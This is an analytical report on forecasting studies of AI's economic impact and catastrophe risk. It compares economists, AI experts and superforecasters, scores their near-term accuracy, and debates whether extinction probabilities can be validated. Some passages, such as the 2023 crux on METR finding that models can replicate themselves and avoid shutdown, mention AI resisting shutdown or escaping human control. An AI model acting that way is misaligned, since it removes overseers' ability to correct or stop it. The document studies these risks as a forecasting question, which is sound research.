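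Disagreement about effects is the variance of A's and B's growth forecasts within each scenario, weighted by the scenario's probability. The variance is 0.64 after rapid progress and 0.04 otherwise, so the weighted total is 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04, or about 0.19. A and B disagree mainly about the pace of progress. If both had given rapid progress a 25% chance, but A expected 10% growth from it and B expected 4%, they would have disagreed entirely about effects.

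The real economists were very different from A and B:

| Share of total variance | A and B | Economists, growth in 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 11% | 0.3% |

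Most of the variance comes from economists being unsure of their own forecasts. Their disagreement with each other about the economic effects of AI was roughly 50 times as large as their disagreement about the pace of AI progress. The same pattern held for the other measures and dates. For labor force participation in 2050, disagreement about effects made up almost 40% of the variance, and disagreement about pace only 0.2%.

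Disagreement about the pace of AI progress explains little of the disagreement about growth because the typical economist thinks pace makes little difference to growth. An economist at the upper quartile gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and one at the lower quartile gives it 6.7%. If both think rapid progress would add about one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts will differ by only 0.13 points. LEAP's economists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and their responses are consistent with this. Their median chance of rapid progress was 20%, twice the 10% median in the main survey, but they forecast the same 2.5% growth for 2025 to 2029.

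Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, but their data don't fully support this. About two-thirds of the economists' disagreement about growth within a given scenario comes from the scenarios with slow or moderate progress, and some of that may be about immigration or trade policy rather than AI. The variance of their forecasts is about three times as large in the rapid-progress scenario, but that scenario contributes less to the total because economists think it is unlikely.

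Combining slow and moderate progress into one scenario also hides disagreement between economists who expect slow progress and those who expect moderate progress. This probably matters little for growth up to 2029, because the economists' median forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points.

The forecasts for 2050 have a more serious problem, because the scenarios stop in 2030 and two economists who both assume rapid progress may imagine very different AI in 2045. The calculation counts this as disagreement about economics, though it is disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have pictured different abilities when they read the same scenario. They think the effect was small, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by imagining faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

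### Why economists expected gradual change

The reason economists gave most often was slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. One economist explained that firms adopting AI must first retrain staff and redesign their work, which costs money but doesn't count as investment in GDP statistics, so productivity can look weak for years before it improves. The computing boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 points a year to productivity growth. The economists' forecasts imply that AI will add about half as much by 2030 and about the same by 2050.

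In his blog post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part in the survey, disputes the comparison with earlier technologies. He argues that those technologies spread slowly because existing firms had to learn to use them. If AI can run a company, new firms staffed mostly by AI could replace the slow ones without waiting to hire and train people. This is a good argument about the rapid scenario, in which AI can already perform at the level of a competent chief executive, but it is weaker for the moderate scenario, in which people still direct most of the work.

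Economists also pointed to bottlenecks in energy, chips and construction. Power plants and data centers take years to build. These delays are a good reason to expect little change by 2030, but they don't explain a forecast for the late 2040s, when builders will have had almost two decades to build them. The blogger expects robots to build more robots, and notes that manufacturing can grow by well over 20% a year. Individual industries have grown that fast, but some economists had already objected that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

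Other economists argued that some work will be hard to automate, and that the parts of the economy that still need people will hold back the rest. They expected care and service jobs to grow from about 46% of the labor force in 2025 to 57% in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. But that scenario already assumes AI can do most physical and mental work as cheaply and reliably as people, which mainly leaves work that customers want a person to do or that the law reserves for people.

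Growth could be fast even if people still had to do a large share of the work. Suppose AI takes over half of all work at no cost, the economy needs both halves in fixed proportions, and the displaced workers all move to the half that still needs people. Output would double. Over 20 years, that would add 3.5 percentage points a year to growth, far more than the one point that economists expected from rapid progress. Human bottlenecks therefore limit how large the economy can eventually become, but they explain forecasts as low as the economists' only in combination with slow adoption.

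Many economists also expected an aging population, less immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset some of the gains. These are sensible reasons for a low overall forecast, but they don't explain as well why rapid AI progress would add so little, because the population will age however fast AI improves.

Several of these arguments reflect a preference for historical trends, much as the skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration assumed that the world changes slowly. Superforecasters relied on past growth even more than economists did. The counterargument is that past growth came from economies limited by the number of workers. If AI can replace workers, building more of it would have the same effect as rapid population growth, and the historical rate would no longer be a good guide.

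### The case for larger effects

Karger and colleagues found that AI experts mentioned largely the same factors as economists, and some of the experts' distinctive concerns were reasons to expect lower growth. AI policy researchers raised the risk of an investment bubble more often than any other group, and industry staff were more likely than economists to mention diminishing returns from AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for the optimistic case in the explanations of the fifth of respondents, from all groups, who forecast the highest growth by 2030. Many of them expected AI to produce major breakthroughs in science and technology that would outweigh any drag from demographics or politics. Economists agreed that AI could contribute most to growth through research. But a discovery raises output only after someone has tested it, won approval for it and built factories to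 produce it, so even a burst of discoveries before 2030 might add little to GDP by then.

Over a longer period, the argument depends on a feedback loop in which AI research improves technology, better technology makes the economy richer, and the added wealth pays for more computers and robots to do research. Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the survey, and Anton Korinek reviewed economic models of this process in 2023. In some of them, growth keeps accelerating if AI can automate both production and research. In a 2024 review, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave about even odds that growth would far exceed recent rates by 2100, provided that AI could broadly replace human labor.

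The argument's weak point is that it requires AI to automate nearly everything in the loop. If experiments still take months, or regulators still need a year to approve a factory, those steps limit the speed of the whole process. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves list regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of controlling AI as reasons for uncertainty. The survey's rapid scenario covers research and robotics, so it comes close to meeting the automation requirement, but it doesn't assume that governments let companies use these capabilities.

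Some of those who forecast high growth questioned whether GDP would mean much in such a world. They wondered whether statisticians would count production in outer space, and whether the United States would still exist. These doubts make the highest forecasts hard to interpret. One economist entered 20% growth for a future of "material utopia for all" but admitted that the number had become almost meaningless.

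### A superforecaster's criticism

The blogger at Bayesian Investor, who took part in both this survey and the 2022 tournament, expected his forecasts to be higher than average but was shocked by how much higher they were. He did not keep his answers to this survey, so he compares the results with his answers to similar questions on LEAP in February 2026. He gave rapid progress a 49% chance and slow progress 3%. His median forecast for economic growth between 2030 and 2050 was 32% a year, which would make the economy about 260 times larger in 20 years, compared with 1.6 times larger at 2.5% a year.

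He mainly objects to separating what AI can do from how quickly it spreads. He thinks the separation works for the next few years, and agrees that most of his disagreement with other participants about 2030 is probably about adoption. He thinks it fails further ahead, because more capable AI would find ways to spread faster. He expects AI and robots to replace most human labor in the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 is moderate or rapid, with perhaps a couple of years' difference in timing. The variance calculation would therefore classify his views on economics as unusual. He would say that his unusual views are about AI in the 2030s, and that other participants seem to imagine its progress stopping in 2030.

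He also suspects that participants relied too heavily on historical data. Karger and colleagues accept that this is possible, since the survey displayed past figures prominently next to each question. Finally, he objects to the makeup of the AI industry sample. The researchers listed 2,209 people in the industry, some more than once, and only 30 finished the survey. He suggests that employees who expected AI to change everything may have been least willing to take a day away from working on it. Nobody has tested this, and such people could instead be overrepresented if those with strong views on AI were keener to share them.

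He estimates that many of the forecasts are too low by a factor of about ten. His own forecast is far outside the range of almost everyone else's, and he doesn't claim to understand fully why. But his criticism of the method doesn't depend on his forecast being right, since someone who expects 3% growth could also accept that a scenario ending in 2030 gives too little information about AI in 2045.

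### From growth to catastrophe

The survey suggests that people who forecast the risk of catastrophe may also disagree less about when powerful AI will arrive than about what will happen afterwards. The earlier studies fit this idea. The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed about extinction even when they assumed AGI had arrived, and both camps in the 2023 study expected powerful AI this century.

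LEAP's median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. Based on these medians, moving 13 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress, about the gap between the lower and upper quartiles of the economists in this survey, would raise someone's overall forecast by only about one point. The two camps in 2023 were almost 20 points apart on the narrower question of existential catastrophe.

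The economists' reasons for expecting gradual change apply less easily to forecasts of AI risk. Slow adoption limits growth because a technology has to spread through thousands of firms before it affects GDP, but a single company might be enough to build a dangerous AI system. Knowing how long factories took to switch to electric motors is also little help in judging whether an AI would resist being turned off. Slow adoption could still reduce the risk by giving governments time to react, but that argument is about politics and safety, in which economists have no special expertise.

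Some economists lowered their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario because they feared war, social unrest or a loss of control over AI. One wrote that such a catastrophe could destroy most of civilization and bring growth down to zero. A low growth forecast therefore does not necessarily mean a low estimate of danger. High growth is ambiguous too, since explosive growth would have made some participants in the 2023 study more worried about AI and others less.

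A median forecast also doesn't show how likely someone thinks a rare catastrophe is. An economist could give a median forecast of 3.5% growth after rapid AI progress and, without contradiction, believe that AI has a 5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, because the median doesn't depend on how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are.

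## Which group's forecasts have been more accurate so far

Nobody can yet score forecasts about 2100, but the 2022 tournament also included questions with much earlier deadlines. By the middle of 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers (the 172 presumably counts each deadline separately). Those 38 covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. FRI published the scores that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

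### No overall winner

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores are spread). That is roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and it could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at roughly the 3rd percentile.

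Yet the typical individual in either group did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and the simple rules do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. People who expect little to happen score well on such questions, so the results are a poor test of who would notice a break with the past, which is what the argument over AI risk is largely about.

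The two groups tied overall, but both overestimated progress in green technology and underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. On AI, the experts' forecasts were closer. Because the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, their greater accuracy on AI may partly reflect a habit of expecting technology to move quickly, which made their green technology forecasts less accurate.

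### Four questions about AI

The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models, on which AI systems scored much higher than either group expected. The last row covers the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
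|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups thought each of these results was less likely than not. On average, the experts gave them 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

The ratio in the last column measures how strongly each result favors the experts. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that either group understands AI progress better. The MATH result should move them to odds of 2.3 to 1 in favor of the experts. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply:

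2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Odds of 65 to 1 are a probability of about 98.5%, which would nearly settle the matter.

But the results are far from independent. The same companies, using the same methods, produced the gains on all four, so a forecaster who underestimated those methods would have missed all four. In the extreme case, the four results count as one and favor the experts by only about 2.8 to 1, or 74%. The right ratio is between 2.8 to 1 and 65 to 1, probably nearer the low end.

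*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the two groups' best guesses about near-term AI were fairly close, although AI specialists tended to expect somewhat earlier dates. AI progress ended up well above both groups' best guesses, and forecasters with similar best guesses can still give quite different probabilities to such a result.

### Why being right about speed does not settle danger

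A forecast of catastrophe depends on how capable AI becomes, whether capable systems would do great harm, and whether people could stop them. Test scores are direct evidence only about the first of these. A forecaster who badly underestimated AI progress could still be right that people will keep control of AI.

Proving the superforecasters wrong about when AGI will arrive would resolve some of their disagreement with the AI experts, but most of it would remain. Even when the superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was only a third of what the AI experts had given for extinction by AI without that assumption.

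Speed still matters, because faster progress gives governments and researchers less time to prepare. Some of the skeptics in the 2023 study also relied heavily on the belief that dangerous AI was far off, and repeated surprises should make them in particular less confident.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between individual forecasters' accuracy and their forecasts of long-run risk. A link could still exist, because thirty-eight questions give only a noisy measure of one person's skill, which makes a real correlation harder to detect. Most of the questions also had little to do with AI. Scoring people only on AI would be more relevant, but progress was faster than expected in all four AI results, so the scores would mainly identify people who had expected fast progress.

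### Forecasts made since 2024

Many newer forecasts have already proved wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people's forecasts of the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters joined through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. The group was unusually worried about AI. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

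| End of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
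| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted test scores well, helped somewhat by new results released around the time of the survey. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%, and the survey's organizers updated the reference figures several weeks in. The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects on the world, expecting a larger rise in public concern than occurred and only about half the actual revenue. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

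They also underestimated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating for this risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did. Many forecasters had doubted that language models could give much help to people with only basic training.

Nearly all of these forecasters leaned the same way on AI risk, so the survey can't show whether worried people predict AI better than unworried ones. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

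LEAP, FRI's recurring panel, includes people with a wider range of views, and its forecasts of AI test scores have been less accurate. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted. But the increase came from only a handful of problems. A commenter under that post noted that the test set had only 15. Earlier models had solved three in total, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

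In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and forecasts for LEAP, made a broader comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He scored superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and himself.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Who made it | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd, higher than most of LEAP | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
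| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Experts also did better than superforecasters in the 2022 results, but Todd's comparison uses newer questions and forecasts made after everyone had seen ChatGPT.

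AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median LEAP expert in the report by Murphy and colleagues expected this much sooner, with a 60% chance by 2040, though that forecast also counted AI substantially helping to solve one. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He now writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet validated the result and may need several years to do so.

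Todd says he missed partly because he saw early gains from low scores as small. A rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a later rise from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds. He also expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to slow down again.

His comparison has some weaknesses. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued publicly in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, though he reports his own failures. Epoch AI also states on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page that its June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, and some of the later rise in scores may come from those corrections. But the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, higher than Todd had expected it to be a year later.

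He also wrote before the forecasts' deadline at the end of 2026. A forecast can be shown to be too low as soon as AI passes it, but it can't be shown to be too high until the deadline, so early scoring finds more forecasts that were too low than too high. The end-of-2025 survey avoids this problem because all its questions had the same deadline, and some of its forecasts of test scores were too high and others too low.

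Forecasts about the wider world have also erred in both directions. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario describing a very fast takeoff, the largest AI company is earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year that month. But AI overall has progressed only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

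Open Philanthropy published an analysis of an earlier tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus. It found that participants had underestimated progress on test scores and overestimated growth in computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Revenue now looks like an exception.

### Where the 2023 cruxes stand

In 2023, the skeptics and concerned experts also made forecasts that can be checked, most of them with deadlines in 2030. The most useful question was whether METR or a similar group would find that leading models could replicate themselves and avoid shutdown. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

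A positive finding would therefore favor the concerned group's forecast by 25 to 1. If there is none by the end of 2030, the result will favor the skeptics by only 99 to 75, or about 1.3 to 1, because the concerned group also thought a positive finding was unlikely. A positive finding could come at any time before that deadline, but a negative result can't be confirmed until then.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI raised its rating for model autonomy, a category that includes self-improvement and avoiding shutdown, from "low" to "medium" in 2025. The change is in the direction the concerned group expected, but it doesn't meet the crux, because OpenAI assessed its own models and "medium" is only the second of four levels.

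There has been more progress on the crux about mathematics, and it favors the skeptics. They gave AI a 20% chance of solving one of several famous open problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's 10%. If mathematicians confirm the September result and the problem is on FRI's list, the skeptics will have better forecast a major advance in AI, though that advance would not make the median skeptic more worried.

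A comparable question in the tournament, which resolves in 2030, asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, will affirm that AGI exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. A yes would favor the experts much more than a no would favor the superforecasters, because the experts gave yes nine times the probability that superforecasters did, while the superforecasters gave no only about 1.1 times the probability that experts did.

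### Whether any record could support a probability of extinction

Arvind Narayanan, the LEAP adviser, and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no forecasting record can validate a probability of extinction. Their reasoning is that an insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, but there is no comparable theory for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reissued the essay in October 2026 because they think today's estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones.

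It is hard to judge from a track record how well someone forecasts rare events, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always reports the true probability. Forecaster G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G reports 1% for an event whose true chance is one in a million. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so G is wrong only about the rarest 1% of events, and by less than one percentage point. Showing with 95% confidence that F is better would take about a hundred million forecasts from each under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

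Those numbers assume that F and G forecast different events, so luck in which events happen outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the rare events, and most of the luck would cancel out. By a rough calculation, telling them apart would then take about 100,000 questions, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. That is not hopeless in principle, but nobody has 1,000 settled questions about rare disasters, let alone ones similar enough to AI extinction for skill to carry over.

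Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think unsure forecasters will choose the high end of their range. This second effect is less clearly a bias, because someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should report about 5%, the average of the two.

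If one had to use these numbers, the two authors would prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters have outperformed domain experts in past research. The tournament's results have since weakened that argument, since the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy overall and the experts did better on AI questions. The two authors accept that skill at predicting AI milestones can be measured and has some value, so by their own standard the milestone results count, but only as evidence about milestone forecasting.

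Ezra Karger argues that publishing probabilities is useful even if no one trusts them. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he says that legislators who hold hearings on AI risk already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely say how large. Once people state a number, others can see where they disagree and ask what the other side has missed. He compares this with economists' surveys of expected inflation, which have run since the 1960s and let anyone track how opinion changes.

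Numerical forecasts make some of the disagreement testable. Calling the risk "serious" or "remote" commits a forecaster to very little. If forecasters also say how likely METR's finding is and how their forecasts would change after it, others can check the stated probability against events and the predicted change against what the forecasters later do. Neither check would show whether 3% or 0.38% was right for 2100, but either could reveal that someone's reasoning about AI had failed. Karger concedes that policymakers have good reason to distrust an unexplained number from strangers on the internet, and that analysts who explain their reasoning are easier to rely on.

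A 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means about 800,000. Taken literally, the higher figure could justify extreme government measures, such as halting AI development, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be reckless to take such measures based on guesses. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they think restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk.

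One commenter under the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse, and that governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk turned out to be high. Another commenter raised a problem for both sides. Astronomers can say how likely an asteroid strike is if nobody intervenes, but AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable in order to sell them. A single probability of extinction therefore combines the danger with a guess about how people will respond, while policymakers need to know how much a particular measure would lower the risk. The MIT panel's paired forecasts, with and without additional measures, come closer to estimating that, though they depend just as much on judgment.

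## How far profession explains the differences

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert thought extinction by AI was eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. When FRI began surveying its expert panel in 2025, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers mostly gave similar forecasts. The people and the questions changed between the two studies, so these results don't establish that a disagreement between professions has faded. In the table below, only the two rows marked A show answers to the same question.

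| Study | Groups | Recruitment | Outcome | Median, unless stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, June–Oct 2022 (A) | 88 superforecasters; 30 AI experts | Open call and professional networks | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13%; 12% |
| Tournament, June–Oct 2022 | 88 superforecasters; 29 AI experts | Same | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38%; 3% |
| Samotsvety, Sept 2022 | 11 forecasters | Invitations to people with strong records | Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 25% (combined figure) |
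| Good Judgment review, Sept 2022–May 2023 | 21 superforecasters, 10 of them AI experts | The company's own forecasters | Power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 | 1% |
| Adversarial collaboration, Apr–May 2023 | 11 skeptics; 11 concerned | Chosen for opposing views | AI causes extinction or a million-year collapse by 2100 | 0.12%; 20% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 655 AI researchers | Authors at six leading venues | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
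| LEAP, first three waves, 2025 | Experts in four fields; superforecasters | Experts chosen for professional standing | 68 forecasts of AI progress and use | Fields differ in 7.8% of comparisons |
| MIT panel, late 2025 | 272 experts | Specialists and officials who deal with AI risk | A million deaths, $100 billion in damage or similar, by 2030 | Mean of 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks |
| Economic survey, Oct 2025–Feb 2026 | 69 economists; 52 AI experts; 38 superforecasters | Invitations from lists; 3% of experts finished | US growth in 2045–2049 after rapid AI progress | 3.5%; 5.3%; 4.0% |
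| LEAP, May–June 2026 (A) | Experts in four fields | Professional standing | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 5% |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | Experts; superforecasters | Same | AI event kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62%; 70% |

In the A rows, the experts' median falls from 12% to 5%, but there is no superforecaster figure for 2026 to compare it with. No row compares economists with AI experts on the chance of a catastrophe.

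### What changed between 2022 and 2026

In 2022, the experts and superforecasters had fairly similar views on AI progress but disagreed widely about danger. Agreement about progress in 2025 is therefore not evidence that they disagree less about danger.

The groups in the main comparison also changed. In 2022, specialists disagreed with superforecasters, while in 2025, four kinds of specialist agreed with each other. People become superforecasters by forecasting accurately, whatever their profession, so the 2022 gap was not strictly between professions.

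LEAP's different recruitment and shorter survey probably explain the experts' lower forecast of catastrophe better than AI progress does, since most people would expect progress to raise the risk. But news can also lower forecasts, as it did for some concerned participants in 2023.

AI progress may instead have narrowed the gap by making superforecasters more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had underestimated this progress more than any other group in the tournament, and on LEAP they have since raised their expectations of AI faster than the experts have.

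Superforecasters in both studies come from much the same pool, so comparing their LEAP median for catastrophe by 2100 with the 2.13% from 2022 would show roughly how much four years of AI progress had changed their views. If their median is still near 2%, the gap with LEAP's experts is a factor of about 2.3, but if it has risen to 5%, the gap has closed.

### How much the groups overlap

Two groups can have medians that are far apart even when many of their members agree. The invented forecasts below show two pairs of groups with identical medians.

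| | Five forecasts | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists, widely spread | 0.001%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 2%, 20% | 0.4% |
| Specialists, widely spread | 0.05%, 0.5%, 3%, 10%, 50% | 3% |
| Generalists, close together | 0.3%, 0.35%, 0.4%, 0.45%, 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Specialists, close together | 2%, 2.5%, 3%, 3.5%, 4% | 3% |

If each generalist is paired with each specialist, the specialist is more worried in all 25 pairs when the forecasts are close together, but in only 17 when they are widely spread. In the widely spread case, someone's group is a poor guide to how worried they are.

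Estimates varied widely within each of the tournament's groups. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability of extinction by AI by 2100, the highest estimate was 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the 29 AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two were far below one in a thousand. Some AI experts were therefore less worried than the median superforecaster.

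A rough calculation shows how little an eightfold gap may explain. Let *d* be the gap between two equally large groups, measured in powers of ten, and *s* the standard deviation within each group on the same scale. The share of all the variation that comes from group membership is

(*d*/2)² / [(*d*/2)² + *s*²].

An eightfold gap makes *d* about 0.9. If a typical forecast differs from the middle of its group by a factor of ten, *s* is 1 and the share is about 17%. If the typical factor is 30, *s* is about 1.48 and the share is about 8%. The spread among the tournament's superforecasters was probably at least that wide.

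However, this comparison depends on the scale. In powers of ten, one in a billion is as far from one in a million as 0.1% is from near certainty, though the first gap would hardly affect anyone's decisions. In percentage points, about half the superforecasters' forecasts are close together near zero, while the experts' forecasts are widely scattered. The count of 17 pairs out of 25 is the same on either scale because it depends only on which forecast is higher.

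The economic survey shows the same pattern. The groups' average probabilities of slow AI progress ranged from 38% to 45%, but the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 16.5% to 60%. Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between groups were small relative to disagreement within them.

Members of some groups agreed more with each other. The forecasts of the two camps of 2023 did not overlap, but FRI had chosen the camps for their opposing views. The tournament's 15 general existential-risk experts mostly differed by no more than a factor of ten to a hundred in their forecasts of extinction by AI. These experts study the same threats and probably read the same authors, so their agreement could come from shared knowledge or shared influences.

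### Knowledge of AI

There is good reason to expect expertise to matter. The risk of extinction by AI depends partly on what the technology will be able to do, which AI researchers understand best. It also depends on whether governments and armies could stop a hostile system, which people experienced in forecasting wars and political crises may judge better.

The tournament gives some support to profession as an explanation, since its experts forecast the four AI results known so far more accurately than the superforecasters did. In the economic survey, AI experts also expected faster growth after rapid AI progress than economists did.

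The Good Judgment review comes closest to isolating the effect of AI expertise, because all its participants were superforecasters and about half were also AI experts. The AI experts were no more worried overall than the others, but the groups were small, and AI experts who take up forecasting may not be typical of their field.

Members of the public whom FRI surveyed alongside the tournament gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. That is close to the AI experts' 3% and about five times the superforecasters' figure, so the superforecasters' low estimates may most need explaining.

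Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. If their concern came mainly from technical knowledge, their forecasts for the next few years should have been extreme too, because such knowledge is most useful over that period.

None of these studies separates knowledge of AI from everything else that comes with the job. The tournament's AI experts also differed from the superforecasters in their social circles and in how much forecasting they had done.

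### Who agreed to take part

About 500 people applied to join the 2022 tournament. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts were a "convenience sample". He said they had closer ties to effective altruism than the superforecasters did, and were younger on average than most people would expect experts to be. He would have preferred to start with a list of about 2,000 people chosen by a clear rule, much as AI Impacts starts with people who have published conference papers.

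Several comparisons suggest that forecasts depend heavily on who is recruited. Samotsvety's members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism gave lower forecasts than the whole group, and LEAP's experts gave less than half the tournament experts' 12% on the same question. LEAP's lower figure may also reflect its mix of fields, because about a third of its experts are policy researchers, while the tournament's figure came from AI specialists alone.

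The AI Impacts survey is evidence against recruitment as the main reason for the 2022 gap. The median among its broad sample of AI researchers was 5%, compared with the tournament experts' 3%, though the survey asked about a somewhat broader outcome. If ties to effective altruism had greatly inflated the tournament experts' figure, the survey's median would probably have been much lower than theirs.

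Another difficulty is that superforecasters are much more willing to take part. In the economic survey, 38 of the 54 invited superforecasters finished, about 70%, compared with 3% of the experts. Suppose a fifth of each group is very worried about AI. If 6% of the worried experts and 2.25% of the others finish, the overall response rate is 3% and worried people make up 40% of the sample, twice their true share. With a 70% response rate, worried superforecasters would make up only 29% of their sample even if all of them took part.

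The bias could also run the other way if worried experts were too busy to reply. Karger and colleagues reweighted only the economists' answers because the other samples were smaller. They advise readers to treat the other groups' results as describing the participants, not their professions.

### Familiarity with the arguments

In both Field's survey and the AI Impacts survey, researchers who knew more about AI risk or had thought more about it tended to be more worried. If learning the arguments caused their concern, experts might be more worried than superforecasters simply because they had read more.

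However, people can read the same material and still disagree widely, as Samotsvety and Good Judgment's reviewers did. The skeptics of 2023 also hardly changed their views after weeks of reading the case for AI risk. People don't seem to need to read about the risk to be concerned either, since most of those whose answers produced the public's 2% estimate had presumably read little about it.

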